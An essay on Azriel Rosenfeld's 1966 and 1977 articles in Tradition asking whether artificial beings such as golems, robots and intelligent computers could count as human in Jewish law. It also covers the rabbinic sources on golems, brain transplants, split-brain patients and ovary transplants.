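# Azriel Rosenfeld's "Human Identity: Halakhic Issues" (1977) and the Orthodox debate on artificial beings

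## Rosenfeld's question and the 1966 article on robots

*Human Identity: Halakhic Issues* (1977) is an article by Azriel Rosenfeld, an American rabbi and computer scientist, on who or what counts as human in Jewish religious law. Rosenfeld took it as settled that a child of human parents is legally human, whatever its shape or mind. He then asked whether an intelligent being with no human parents, and perhaps no human body, could also be legally human. He concluded that such a being could, conceivably even if it were a computer. The article appeared in the spring issue of *Tradition*, a journal published by the Rabbinical Council of America, an association of Orthodox rabbis. It continued an argument that Rosenfeld had begun in the same journal with *Religion and the Robot* (1966).

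Rosenfeld (1931–2004) received rabbinic ordination in 1952 and earned doctorates in Hebrew literature from Yeshiva University (1955) and in mathematics from Columbia (1957). At the University of Maryland he became a founder of computer image analysis, the study of how to use computers to interpret pictures. In its profile *Azriel Rosenfeld*, the IEEE Computer Society credits him with writing the field's first textbook in 1969 and founding its first journal in 1972. He also served as president of the Association of Orthodox Jewish Scientists.

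### Arguing from precedent

Halakha is Jewish law, which rabbis have developed from the Bible. The Mishnah is a collection of laws from about 200 CE, and the Talmud records later rabbis' debates over it. Rabbis then wrote codes, the most important of which is the sixteenth-century Shulhan Arukh. They also wrote a large body of responsa, which are answers to particular questions that later authorities may cite as precedent. Halperin, in *Modern Perspectives on Medical Halacha*, describes halakha as covering all human activity, from conception to the last breath. When a new technology appears, a rabbi looks for an old case that resembles it, and much of the argument is over which resemblances matter.

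In *Refrigeration, Resuscitation and the Resurrection*, Rosenfeld (1967) asked whether the wife of a man frozen at death was a widow, free to remarry. A few people had already arranged to have their bodies frozen in the hope of a later cure. Rosenfeld looked for precedents among people who return from the dead in the Bible and Talmud. One was the boy whom the prophet Elisha revived. According to an early rabbinic commentary, the boy's body had made the house ritually impure, so he had really been dead. Another was a rabbi whom a colleague killed at a Purim feast and restored by prayer the next day. The eighteenth-century authority Hayyim Azulai was inclined to think that the revived rabbi's marriage had survived. Rosenfeld noted that nobody could have counted on those miracles, whereas doctors with a working technique would expect to revive a frozen patient. He concluded that a person is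 not legally dead while natural means can still restore life. The argument about artificial beings also depends on using miracle stories as evidence in legal questions about technology.

The freezing paper gets only a note in the 1977 article. Rosenfeld's introduction there names four others that he was continuing:

- *Religion and the Robot* (1966) asked whether an intelligent machine, or any other being without human parents, could be legally human.
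- "The Heart, the Head, and the Halakhah" (1970), in a New York medical journal, asked which organ carries a person's identity.
- *Generation, Gestation, and Judaism* (1971) asked who is the mother of a fetus that doctors move from one womb to another. Rosenfeld chose the biological mother, because a Talmudic passage has the soul enter at conception.
- *Judaism and Gene Design* (1972) took up genetic engineering. My Jewish Learning credits Rosenfeld with the argument that genes are too small to see and so fall outside what Jewish law forbids.

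### A robot that asks to convert

Rosenfeld opened the 1966 article by saying that the computers of the day could not think and that artificial intelligence, his own field, had been "somewhat oversold". Its programs could play a good game of checkers, hold a simple conversation on a few subjects and learn to classify patterns. But he knew of no reason why an intelligent computer should be impossible. It might have to be as complex as a human brain, but he regarded that difference in complexity as a matter of degree.

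Rosenfeld defined "intelligent" using the test that the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator converses by teletype with a computer that answers as though it were a person. For Rosenfeld, the computer passes only if the interrogator cannot detect the deception "no matter how long and how ingeniously he tries". He used the word "robot" only for a machine that passes, so by definition the robots in the article can converse like people.

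Rosenfeld expected such a machine to demand civil rights, union hours and the vote. It would also claim free will and an immortal soul, and science could not refute the claim because no instrument detects souls. He asked whether religion could, and gave a practical case: if a robot asked to convert to Judaism, could anyone conceivably grant the request? He never returned to the convert specifically. A candidate for conversion must be human, and the rest of the article is about that condition.

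Rosenfeld considered other hard cases besides robots. One was a patient whose body, and finally brain, surgeons replace with machinery. Another was a baby grown from synthetic sperm and egg (an "android", in the science-fiction usage he followed), which would differ from an ordinary baby only in its origin. He also included the offspring of a human and an ape, and dolphins, which would resemble us only in their minds if they turned out to be as intelligent as people.

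He proposed three criteria that might decide them. The first was human parentage. If a human must be "born of woman", robots, androids and dolphins all fail at once. Adam had no parents either, but Rosenfeld explained Adam's status by God's special creation, with everyone since descended from him. (A believer in evolution, he remarked, could not require human parents at all, since at some point a human child must have had ape parents.)

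The second possible criterion was human form. In Genesis, God creates Adam in the divine image, and although God has no body, the law might still require a human shape. This criterion would exclude the dolphin but include the android, and it might even include a robot in a human-shaped shell.

The third, intelligence, stood in for the soul. In Genesis, Adam becomes "a living soul", which the Targum, the ancient Aramaic translation, renders as "a speaking spirit". A classical Jewish scheme likewise divides the world into the silent (minerals), the growing (plants), the living (animals) and the speaking (people). Because parrots also talk, Rosenfeld followed Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, who explained the human kind of speech as *de'ah ve-dibbur*, intelligence and speech. Rosenfeld noticed that this is very close to what Turing proposed to measure.

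Most of what Rosenfeld later claimed for machines depends on that observation, because it replaces a property nobody can inspect with one that anyone can test by teletype. He stated that if intelligence is the visible sign of a soul, then androids, robots and even dolphins may have souls, but he did not supply the argument this premise needs. The Aramaic phrase describes what Adam had after God breathed life into him, and it does not follow that anything able to converse has received the same thing.

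### Human form and the newborn of Prague

The legal sources rarely define "human" explicitly, so Rosenfeld used a practical test. He considered a creature halakhically human if killing it is murder, and not human if the law permits killing it.

The strongest text in favor of requiring human form is Mishnah Niddah 3:1, on the ritual impurity that follows childbirth. (Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Niddah.3.2* gives it with a different numbering.) After a boy the mother observes seven days of impurity and thirty-three of purity, and after a girl fourteen and sixty-six. R. Meir applied the same periods when a woman miscarried something shaped like an animal or a bird. The sages disagreed, saying that "anything which has no human form is no child". Rosenfeld pointed out that they could have ruled simply that the mother is clean. They said instead that what she bore is not a child, which seems to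 put it outside the human race even though its mother is a woman. In the Talmud the test comes down to the face, so a child with a human face is human however deformed its body, while one with an animal face fails the test even if its body is perfectly human.

Rosenfeld contrasted this with a responsum by R. Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague (1754–1826), a pupil of R. Yechezkel Landau and a judge in his court, according to Sefaria's *Elazar Fleckeles*. A man had reported the birth of a son with a large red growth like a crown on his head, red eyes high on the forehead and a crooked mouth directly beneath them. The rest of the body was human. The rabbi who forwarded the case thought the Mishnah might justify letting the child die. Fleckeles answered that he could not see the connection, because the sages had said "not a child" only about the mother's impurity. He ruled that hurting this child, or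 even causing its death indirectly, counted as murder.

Rosenfeld reported that nobody had disputed the decision since. He could also have cited a much older ruling that agrees with it. Jakobovits's *Neonatal Euthanasia* (1986) cites *Sefer Hasidim*, a German-Jewish work from around 1200, which forbids killing a baby born with teeth and a tail "like an animal".

So human form is not necessary, at least for a child with a human mother. But the ruling is a little narrower than Rosenfeld made it. The Prague baby had a badly distorted face, a less severe deformity than the animal face discussed in the Talmud. And Fleckeles saved the child by separating two areas of law, so that a birth may fail to count as a "child" for purity and still count as a person for homicide. Rosenfeld inferred "it is legally human" from "killing it is murder", as if being legally human were a single status that holds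 for every purpose. The difference could matter a good deal for a robot that wanted to convert.

Human form is not sufficient either, since a statue has it. The Talmud also briefly discusses an animal's unborn young that has human form, but only to decide whether one may eat it after slaughtering the mother. Nobody in the discussion suggests that it might be human.

### The deaf-mute and the "idiot"

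Intelligence at first seemed a more plausible requirement for being human, though it could only be potential intelligence, since a newborn is fully human in law. Talmudic law does not hold deaf-mutes and "idiots" (the sources' terms) responsible for the commandments. R. Yaakov Hagiz (1620–1674) inferred from this that someone who killed such a person might not be culpable, and that one might not be allowed to break the Sabbath to save such a person's life, as one must for anyone else. He suggested that people might call them "man" only because of their human shape, as they might mistake an ape for one. But he left the matter for further study, because a deaf-mute has at least some intelligence and is hard to class as an animal. The *Minchat Chinukh*, a later work on the commandments, cites the passage with no sign of disapproval.

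R. Yisrael Meir HaKohen disagreed with Hagiz in the *Mishnah Berurah*, his widely used commentary on part of the Shulhan Arukh. He wrote that of course one breaks the Sabbath to save a deaf-mute or an idiot, that murdering either carries the death penalty, and that he did not understand why Hagiz had been in doubt. Rosenfeld added that R. Yaakov Emden had already taken the point about murder for granted in the eighteenth century. Later Orthodox writers have agreed with him. Jakobovits cites the same passage of the *Mishnah Berurah* for the rule that saving a mentally impaired person overrides other laws exactly as saving anyone else does.

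Jakobovits also explains why he refuses any intelligence test. If a person with an IQ of 10 had no full claim to life, what about one with 30, or 50, or 80? Once a threshold exists, every life has only a relative value. Rosenfeld's article survives this objection because he argued only that intelligence might qualify a robot as human, never that a lack of it could disqualify someone born human.

### Mountain men and sea people

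Both disputes ended in favor of the child of human parents, and Rosenfeld concluded that human parentage is sufficient for human status. To find out whether it is also necessary, he looked for a creature without human parents that the law treats as human, starting with animals. An essay in Ancient Jew Review places the early rabbis' ideas on human and animal reproduction in three tractates of the Mishnah: Niddah, Bekhorot and Kilayim. Rosenfeld had used Niddah to discuss human form, and he found his two borderline animals in Bekhorot and Kilayim.

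The *adnei ha-sadeh* appears in Kilayim as a wild animal, but R. Yosi held that its corpse defiles as a human corpse does. Several commentators describe it as fully human in form. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, added that it makes unintelligible sounds like human speech, and a later commentator identified it with the orangutan. Some details of the law treat it like a person, but the commentators also describe people hunting and killing it without suggesting that this is murder, so it is not human by Rosenfeld's test.

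In the standard text of Bekhorot, *dulfanim*, probably dolphins, "procreate like humans", which may mean only that they are mammals. Rashi and the medieval glosses called Tosafot had a slightly different text, in which dulfanim can interbreed with humans, and Rashi took them for mermen, half human and half fish. Nobody seems to have ruled on the offspring's status. Rosenfeld found no evidence that a dulfan is legally human, but also no statement that it is not. He thought the Talmud would surely have mentioned a land animal that was legally human, so he took its silence as evidence that there are none. He considered this argument weaker for sea creatures and much weaker for creatures on other planets.

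| Criterion | Required of a child of human parents? | Sufficient without human parents? |
|---|---|---|
| Human form | No: Fleckeles's ruling on the newborn | No: the adnei ha-sadeh and the human-shaped young of an animal |
| Intelligence | No: the *Mishnah Berurah* on the deaf-mute and the "idiot" | Open: neither animal clearly has a human mind |

The unresolved case is the one that matters for a robot. Rosenfeld turned to the golem, the artificial man of Jewish tradition, because an animal that babbles on a mountainside is no guide to a machine that can converse convincingly with any interrogator. In the golem he found reason to think that human parentage might not be required for human status.

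He ended the article by defending the research itself. Some religious people held that anyone who tried to build intelligent machines or synthesize life was repeating the sin of the Tower of Babel and competing with God. Rosenfeld granted that such motives existed "behind the Iron Curtain", where cybernetics had ideological prestige, but he saw no reason for them to prevail elsewhere. The commentators on the Talmud's golem story gave him some support. One wrote that making such a creature is not proper, but his reason applied only to making it by calling directly on divine aid. Another called making one entirely permissible. Rosenfeld defended the motive and the method. He did not ask in 1966 whether anyone should make a being that it might be murder to switch off, although his own test of human status leads directly to that question. He finished with a verse from Psalms that tells God, "Your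 eyes have seen my unformed self". The Hebrew for "my unformed self" is *golmi*, "my golem", and Rosenfeld drew on it for his closing line, "Let us build our golems in the sight of God."

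## The golem and the intelligent computer

The Talmud tells of an artificial man in a few lines at Sanhedrin 65b. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, said that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only sin stood between them and God. He then made a man and sent him to a colleague, R. Zeira, who spoke to the man and got no answer. "You were created by one of the members of the group," R. Zeira told him, in the translation on Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?*, and ordered him back to his dust. The next lines describe two rabbis who met every Friday to study *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", a mystical work on combinations of letters. Through this study they created a calf, which they ate on the Sabbath. Rashi supposed that Rava had used the same book.

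Rosenfeld applied his usual test to this story in 1966. R. Zeira destroyed the golem. The Talmud counts him among the four pious men of Babylonia, as Navon (2025) notes in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, and such a man would not have committed murder, so the golem was not human. Its silence alone could not have shown this, because killing a mute person is also murder. The Orthodox rabbi J. David Bleich (1998), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, argues that R. Zeira must have known what the golem was before he spoke to it.

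Rosenfeld translated R. Zeira's words as "You are artificial". Most translators take the Aramaic *havraya* to mean "companions", which would mean R. Zeira was recognizing a colleague's work. Rosenfeld's version makes being artificial sound like the golem's fault, which did not help his argument that an artificial being might be human.

### Does a golem count toward a minyan?

R. Zevi Ashkenazi (1658–1718), later known as the Hakham Zevi, turned the story into a legal question in *Chakham Tzvi.93*, where he asked whether such a man could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten for communal prayer. He had a family interest in the story because his ancestor R. Elijah of Chelm was said to have made a golem. His short answer now appears in "countless discussions" of AI and Judaism, according to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025).

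The ten must be Israelites, because the verse behind the rule refers to God being sanctified "within the children of Israel". But the Talmud treats anyone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. Ashkenazi suggested that the handiwork of the righteous might be their offspring in the same way, in which case a golem made by a rabbi would be a Jew. Bleich calls this step astonishing. He traces it to a midrash (a rabbinic commentary on the Bible) that describes good deeds as the offspring of the righteous but doesn't mention things they make.

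Ashkenazi then rejected his own suggestion, reasoning that R. Zeira would not have removed something so useful from the world if it could have completed a minyan. He had to argue from usefulness because he thought that destroying a golem was not bloodshed in any case. Genesis 9:6 is usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed". The Hebrew has no commas, and the Talmud also reads it as forbidding the shedding of the blood of "a man within a man", meaning a fetus. Ashkenazi inferred that the crime covers only the killing of someone who formed inside a human being, which Rava's man had not.

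In 1966 Rosenfeld found it encouraging that Ashkenazi used the "man within a man" argument only for "one specific halakhic point", when he could have settled the whole question by pointing out that a golem has no human parents. Perhaps, then, human manufacture can take the place of human descent.

Ashkenazi's specific point, however, concerned homicide, which was Rosenfeld's own test of who is human. If Ashkenazi was right, a golem might be a man, and even a Jew, whom it is permitted to kill because he never had a mother. In that case, R. Zeira's destruction of the golem does not show whether it was human. Anyone who keeps Rosenfeld's test would have to conclude that being human requires human gestation after all. Rosenfeld also softened the responsum a little by reporting a suggestion that there might be no death penalty for murdering a golem, whereas Ashkenazi wrote that the prohibition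 of bloodshed does not apply. The 1977 article leaves the argument out.

Ashkenazi's argument is weak, and Rosenfeld could have answered it. Bleich gives three objections. The first comes from R. Gershon Hanokh Leiner (1839–1891), a Hasidic leader in Radzyn, Poland, who pointed out that Adam had no mother either, so on Ashkenazi's reading anyone could have murdered Adam with impunity. Second, the Talmud's reading of the verse extends the law of murder to the fetus without excluding anyone else. Third, the verse belongs to the laws given to Noah, which bind non-Jews, while other verses forbid Jews to murder. Navon reports that a few later writers repeated Ashkenazi's claim, but that the contemporary authority R. Asher Weiss considers it entirely without precedent.

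Ashkenazi's son, R. Yaakov Emden, excluded the golem for a different reason. Deaf-mutes, "idiots" and children do not count toward a minyan, although they are Jews and killing them is a crime. Emden held that Rava's man had even less claim to be counted, since he had no intelligence at all. He argued that the man could not hear, because a creature able to hear would also have been able to speak, and that he had carried out Rava's errand only by following gestures, as a trained dog does. Emden called him an animal in human shape.

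### The argument of 1977

Rosenfeld based the later version mainly on two observations about these rulings. The authorities who excluded the golem from the minyan mentioned its lack of intelligence, and none gave its lack of human parents as the reason. His main examples were Emden and the Maharsha, a sixteenth- and seventeenth-century commentator who wrote that R. Zeira destroyed the golem because it lacked speech, the power of the soul. Rosenfeld concluded that an intelligent golem could apparently count toward a minyan, which would seem to make it human.

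Up to this point, the article stayed close to the 1966 argument. Its most important new source was Leiner's *Sidrei Taharot*, a work on ritual purity to which Rabbi David S. Shapiro had directed Rosenfeld. Leiner asked whether a dead golem defiles as a human corpse does. He took Rava's saying about the righteous to mean that a person wholly free of sin could make a complete man, no different from the one God made. Rava had not reached that level, so his golem was defective. A human mute has the basic power of speech but cannot use his mouth, whereas the golem lacked that power altogether, so R. Zeira was permitted to kill it. (The article mistakenly attributes part of this explanation to Rashi.) If the righteous did make a complete man, Leiner wrote, he would have "the legal status of true man" for impurity, for the minyan and for everything else. Leiner cited the *Sefer ha-Bahir*, an early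 mystical text, in which Rava's man would have answered if not for "your sins".

In 1966 Rosenfeld had no source as explicit as this. He argued only that an intelligent golem "might well" have been human, and he was unsure that one was possible. The Maharsha's comment can mean that no human can make a creature that speaks. Another early commentary, the *Yad Ramah*, says only that Rava had no help from above in giving his creature speech, which leaves room for someone else to succeed. Rosenfeld proposed waiting to see what artificial intelligence research would accomplish. In 1977 he wrote that "virtually all the authorities agree" that an intelligent golem would be human "in all respects".

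Rosenfeld then extended the argument to computers in two steps. First, the golems in the sources were made of dust, so material should not matter, and a mechanical being should qualify as well as a biological one. Second, shape should not matter either. A child of human parents is human whatever its form, and if manufacture can replace parentage, the same rule might apply to a manufactured being. He therefore found it "conceivable" that even an intelligent computer could be halakhically human.

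The step about shape is the weaker of the two. The law overlooks a newborn's deformity because its parents are human. Extending this rule to a computer requires that being made by humans count as having human parents for this purpose too. Rosenfeld's only support for that was Ashkenazi's discarded comparison with the orphan and Leiner's remark about the creations of the righteous, and both men were thinking of something that looked human.

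### Joseph's brothers and the supernatural golem

Rosenfeld also reported texts that weigh against counting a golem as a "man". The *Darkhei Teshuvah*, a commentary on part of the Shulhan Arukh, discusses whether meat is kosher if a golem slaughtered the animal while others stood by. At first the answer seems to be yes. The rabbis thought it worth debating whether a golem counts toward a minyan, so it cannot be wholly outside the category of "man", and even a deaf-mute may slaughter under supervision. The commentary then cites a contrary source, the *Shelah* of R. Isaiah Horowitz, which discusses the biblical story in which Joseph brings his father bad reports of his brothers. Horowitz suggested that the brothers had used the Book of Creation to make a female golem, and that Joseph saw them with her, took her for a real woman and accused them of fornication. If a golem had even a deaf-mute's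 status, the brothers would have been guilty. The *Darkhei Teshuvah* infers that a golem is not a "man" in any respect.

Rosenfeld answered that the authorities disagreed only about an unintelligent golem, and that even the Maharsha might agree that an intelligent one was human. That may be right about the Maharsha, but it does not answer Horowitz, whose passage Grossman (2024) quotes at more length in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*. Horowitz explains that the animals the brothers made needed no ritual slaughter because they came from holy names and were not "the product of biological reproduction", and he treats the female in the same way. Rosenfeld had observed that none of the authorities who kept the golem out of the minyan cited its lack of human parents, but Horowitz, whose text Rosenfeld knew through the *Darkhei Teshuvah*, relies entirely on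 the creature's origin and does not consider its intelligence.

The other unfavorable source was the *Zafenat Paneah*, the responsa of R. Yosef Rozin (1858–1936). Rozin considered whether a golem counts toward a minyan and answered that anything made with the Book of Creation is outside "the category of reality". In his view, it is neither man nor animal, the commandments do not apply to it, and it does not count for any purpose. Bleich remarks that, if Rozin meant this literally, one could cut a golem's hair on the Sabbath, when cutting hair is normally forbidden as work. Rosenfeld replied that Rozin's ruling concerns supernatural creation and would not cover a golem made by natural means.

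He used the same distinction to deal with the condition that only a sinless person can make a complete man. He wrote that this condition presumably applies to the Book of Creation and not to advanced technology.

This reverses Rosenfeld's 1966 position. He had listed the commentators' theories of how Rava made his man, including the Divine Name, magic and natural means, and had seen "little ground for making legal distinctions" between the results. That view counted against robots, because whatever R. Zeira's act proved about a mystical golem would also hold for a machine. In 1977 he relied on the distinction twice, without mentioning that he had changed his mind.

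The later view has some support. The medieval commentator R. Menahem Meiri held that the ban on sorcery does not cover creatures made by natural action, and he believed books of natural science showed that one could produce living things without sexual reproduction. According to Navon, Meiri also thought that the Talmud's doubts about miraculously created beings did not extend to things made naturally. Rosenfeld cited neither passage. Weiss, however, writing about laboratory-grown meat, calls the method of creation irrelevant to what a thing is. In 1966 Rosenfeld had quoted a fourteenth-century writer, Shem Tov ibn Shaprut, who took *Sefer Yetzirah* to mean natural science. If ibn Shaprut was right, both Rozin's objection and Rosenfeld's distinction fail.

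The distinction also makes the favorable precedents harder to apply to anything made in a laboratory, since they too are about supernatural golems. Leiner was discussing what a perfectly righteous person could make with *Sefer Yetzirah*, and Grossman notes that Leiner meant only people like the four whom the Talmud describes as dying without any sin of their own. Ashkenazi's comparison with the orphan also concerned the handiwork of the righteous.

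Rosenfeld might have defended the asymmetry by looking at the reasons behind each ruling. Rozin objected to the supernatural process itself, so his objection lapses when the process is natural. Leiner denied that Rava's golem was human because it could not speak, and a machine might acquire speech by any means. I find it plausible that Leiner's objection was to the lack of speech, but less plausible that he would accept speech acquired by any means, because in his account a golem speaks only when its maker's holiness has made it complete.

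### "Virtually all the authorities agree"

Leiner is the only authority in the 1977 article who states that an intelligent golem would be human. The article says only that the Maharsha "might agree" and that Emden's reason "seems to imply" it. The article omits several important writers. R. Moshe Cordovero, a sixteenth-century kabbalist in Safed, thought it preposterous that a person could bring a soul down into such a body, and he allowed the golem only "mere life". The Hazon Ish, R. Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz, a leading authority of the twentieth century, thought that a being made with the Book of Creation has no claim to the rights of a Jew, and probably none to those of a human being.

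R. Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, in the nineteenth century, took nearly the opposite view, in an argument he said he had dreamed. Golems keep growing, he wrote, and R. Zeira may have destroyed the Talmud's golem before it became dangerous. Emden told a similar story about R. Elijah of Chelm, whose golem scratched his face as he removed the holy name that kept it alive. If R. Zeira acted because of the danger, the Talmud's story no longer shows that a golem is not human. This explanation is a little awkward, since one may not normally kill a person for what he might become. R. Tzadok also assumed that a golem has reason, because its maker creates it as an adult. In his view, it cannot speak because it lacks a "portion of God from above".

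Bleich and Grossman disagree about what status R. Tzadok gives the golem. Bleich reads him as holding that it is "human in every sense", and even a Jew, because a righteous Jew made it. Grossman reads him as giving it the status of a non-Jewish human, and as granting that it is a Jew only for the sake of argument, to show that even then it could not join a minyan, because the commandments do not bind it. Grossman's reading makes R. Tzadok more consistent, and Bleich himself finds the combination of views curious. On either reading, R. Tzadok's golem has reason and is human but stands outside the commandments, so it falls some way short of being "human in all respects".

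Bleich sorts the authorities into four groups. The last column below applies his grouping to Rosenfeld's claim.

| Status of a golem | Who holds this, according to Bleich | What follows if it is intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| An animal | *Hesed le-Avraham* (a seventeenth-century kabbalistic work), Emden, possibly Ashkenazi | They do not discuss the case |
| Human in every sense | R. Tzadok | It is human, but the commandments do not bind it |
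| Human only if it can speak | The Maharsha, Leiner | It is human |
| Not a living creature at all | Rozin | It is still not human, at least if its origin is supernatural |

Cordovero would make a fifth group, Bleich notes, since he ranked the golem above an animal, but the difference has no legal effect.

Only the third group supports Rosenfeld's claim as he stated it. The stricter authorities never mention a golem with reason. Bleich considers whether they would accept one and judges this "possible, but not demonstrable", whereas Rosenfeld had treated their silence as agreement. Navon comes close to doing the same, citing Bleich's note and then concluding that even these thinkers "would agree".

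Emden's ruling shows why the silence is weak evidence. A person who lacks understanding cannot count toward a minyan, but neither can a non-Jew, however intelligent. Even if Emden excluded the golem because it had no intelligence, an intelligent golem might still be excluded for another reason. Rosenfeld had a better argument in 1966, when he pointed out that these writers were looking for extra reasons to exclude the golem and never used the most obvious one, its lack of parents. This has some force, but one of the writers he listed, R. Yehudah Leib Katz, gave a reason that fits any explanation of why golems do not count. Katz observed that the Talmud's R. Eliezer once freed a slave to complete a minyan, when he could have made a golem if golems counted.

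Treating speech as the deciding test raises a further difficulty. The Maharsha and Cordovero held that the golem lacked a soul, and they took its silence as evidence. Confronted with a talking computer, they could conclude either that God had given it a soul or that speech had never been reliable evidence of one. The *Yad Ramah* leaves room for the first conclusion because it mentions help from above. Rosenfeld needed that conclusion too, but he did not argue for it in either article.

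Rosenfeld was also less definite in 1977 about what intelligence is. The 1966 article had used the Turing Test, and by that definition a robot could have held a conversation with R. Zeira. The later article does not mention the test. In it, Rosenfeld suggested that intelligent dolphins and Martians might also have human status. He reasoned that if a man-made being counts as though God had made it, then intelligent creatures that God did make may count as human too, whatever their shape. He connected intelligence with verbal communication but declined to define it further. He thought that chimpanzees that had learned to sign simple sentences were presumably not intelligent enough, but he left open where to draw the line.

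## Transplanted brains, clones and copied persons

In the rest of the 1977 article, Rosenfeld asked which person a being is, and whether two beings could be the same person. He discussed transplant patients, clones and copied people, then applied his answers to computers.

### The man with two heads

Many passages in the Bible and Talmud seem to place a person's identity in the heart. One view in the Talmud is that rescuers should check the heart to tell whether someone under a fallen building is still alive. Bedzow, Loike and Stadlan (2020), in *We Shouldn't Wait for Heaven*, translate Rashi's explanation as "his soul beats there". Heart transplants had made the question urgent by the 1970s. Critics argued that surgeons killed the donor if they took out his heart before he was entirely dead. Rosenfeld pointed out that if identity lies in the heart, the operation saves the donor, who goes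 on living in another body, and kills the recipient.

Rosenfeld thought that one could make a case for the brain from the Talmud's discussion of a man with two heads. In Sefaria's translation, a sage named Peleimu asks on which head such a man should wear phylacteries, the small boxes of biblical verses that men put on for prayer. R. Yehuda HaNasi tells him to go into exile or accept excommunication for asking something so ridiculous. Just then a man whose firstborn son has two heads arrives and asks how much he must pay the priest to redeem the child, and he is told to pay double the usual sum. Rosenfeld observed that people asked whether a man with two heads was one person or two, but never asked this about a man with two hearts.

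This is thin evidence, since a second heart, unlike a second head, would be hidden. The double payment doesn't prove that the child is two people either, because the Talmud derives it from a verse that sets the price "by the skull". The medieval glosses that Rosenfeld cited add a story, which Ohr Somayach's *Ask the Rabbi #104* retells. A man with two heads demanded a double share of his father's estate. King Solomon covered one head and poured hot water on the other, and both heads cried out. This showed that having two heads did not make the man two people, so he was due only one share. But the story connects identity with shared feeling, which suits the brain better than the heart.

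Other Orthodox writers took the heart more seriously. Writing about artificial hearts in another instalment of *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, Bleich treated it as a real legal question whether someone with a mechanical heart is still a human being.

### A's brain in B's body

If identity lies in the brain and surgeons put A's brain into B's body, the patient who wakes up is A. Rosenfeld did not ask whether A survives the operation. Decapitation is one of the Talmud's signs of death, which is why Bedzow and colleagues examine it in their article on head transplants. On a strict reading, A would be dead before he reached the new body. Rosenfeld could have answered with the rule from his paper on freezing, since the surgeons would expect to revive A.

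A's legal sex, however, would follow the new body. Rosenfeld found it "insupportable" to regard a male body as legally female, or the reverse. He likewise wrote that although Jewish law presumably forbids a functional sex-change operation, once surgeons have performed one "we would surely have to recognize its validity".

Many Orthodox authorities do not accept that surgery changes a person's legal sex. Gray (2015), in *The Transitioning of Jewish Biomedical Law*, describes a dispute that began before Rosenfeld's article. R. Eliezer Waldenberg ruled in 1967 that it does, and that it ends the patient's marriage without a divorce document. On the dominant view, chromosomes determine legal sex, and surgery cannot change them. The brain transplant is an easier case for Rosenfeld than the operation he compared it to, because B's body has had its sexual organs since birth and every cell outside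 the brain has B's chromosomes. But R. Edan Ben-Ephraim, who wrote a book on the subject in 2004, connects legal sex with the soul and the body's original form, and on his view A might well keep his old status.

Rosenfeld then imagined a machine keeping A's brain alive without a body. If A can communicate, perhaps through devices that read his nerve impulses, he is certainly alive. A mechanical body has no sex, so Rosenfeld suggested still treating A as a man, but a "castrated" one.

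A mechanical golem is harder to classify because it never had a sex. The golem of Joseph's brothers was female, and the golems in the minyan debate must have been male, since only men count. Rosenfeld proposed treating a sexless golem as a *tumtum*, a person of unknown sex, or defining a new category of sexless individuals. Bleich rules out the second option in principle when he writes, in a column on artificial hearts, that halakha "does not enjoy the luxury of formulating new categories". The first option fits poorly because "unknown" suggests that there is a sex to discover. The problem also affects the classic test of a golem's status, whether it counts toward a minyan, since a computer might be fully human and still not count because it is not a man.

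### Mixed creatures and divided brains

Rosenfeld also considered an animal's brain in a human body and a human brain in an animal's body, using a passage in the Jerusalem Talmud (Niddah 3:2). There R. Yohanan applies the rule that the face decides whether a creature is a child, and the Talmud replies with two absurd scenes. In the first, a creature with a human body and an animal's face is reading from the Torah, and people tell it, "Come and be slaughtered." In the second, a creature with an animal's body and a human face is plowing a field, and people tell it to marry its dead brother's childless widow or perform the ceremony that releases her. Rosenfeld concluded that a face cannot make an animal human. He argued that it would be just as absurd to call an animal's brain human because it occupies a human body.

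The first scene would have supported Rosenfeld's argument about computers, but he did not use it there. Slaughtering the creature is absurd because it can read the Torah, which means it has a human mind. In the second scene, the creature at the plow apparently has a human mother too, since the Mishnah under discussion concerns what a woman has miscarried. Rosenfeld's own rule makes a creature with that parentage human, yet he used this one as an example of an animal.

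He next asked which part of the brain determines identity. Since he connected intelligence with speech, he speculated that it might be the speech centers, or at least the half of the brain that contains them, normally the left. This led him to the split-brain patients whom the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga had described in 1972. Surgeons had cut the main connections between the two halves of these patients' brains to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. The patients behaved quite normally except under special tests. When experimenters showed a picture on the left side of the visual field, only the right half of the brain received it, and the patient could not say what it was. He could still pick out the object in the picture with his left hand, which the right half controls, but would then deny knowing why he had chosen it.

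Rosenfeld conjectured that the two halves of a patient's brain could develop different personalities if their experiences differed enough. He asked whether such a patient might be two people in one body and count as two toward a minyan. He also raised the cases of a patient with two speaking personalities and someone possessed by a *dybbuk*, a wandering spirit, but he didn't try to resolve any of them.

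His earlier arguments suggest part of an answer. He could not easily say that only the speaking half is human, because he accepted that a mute child of human parents is human, and the silent half also has human parents. Under King Solomon's test, the patient would also tend to count as two people, at least in the laboratory, where one half does not know what the other has seen.

### Whose child is it?

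Rosenfeld held that if A lives in B's body and has a child, the child is A's, even though the egg or sperm comes from B. He relied on early twentieth-century rulings about ovary transplants. Reichman (1998), in *The Halakhic Chapter of Ovarian Transplantation*, traces those rulings to an American surgeon, Robert Morris, who reported in 1906 that a woman had given birth after he removed her ovaries and grafted in a piece of another woman's ovary. Morris himself wondered whether some of the patient's own ovarian tissue had remained.

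Most of the rabbis in Reichman's account who discussed ovary transplants considered the recipient the mother. R. Binyamin Arye Weiss compared the transplanted ovary to a young branch grafted onto an older tree. Jewish law forbids the fruit of a tree's first three years, but the grafted branch takes on the older tree's status. Rosenfeld wrote that the rulings "completely" ignored the source of the organs, but Reichman also found a rabbi who considered the donor the only mother and others who thought that both women contributed. R. Yekutiel Kamelhar, whom Rosenfeld quoted, supposed that the new ovary might merely stimulate the recipient's own fertility, in which case there would be no reason to ask whose egg it was.

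Rosenfeld extended the rulings to altered genes, but saw a difficulty in that a woman with an animal's ovaries might then bear offspring that were genetically animal but legally human. He suggested that modern genetics might justify reversing the rulings, at least enough to forbid the child to marry the relatives of either woman.

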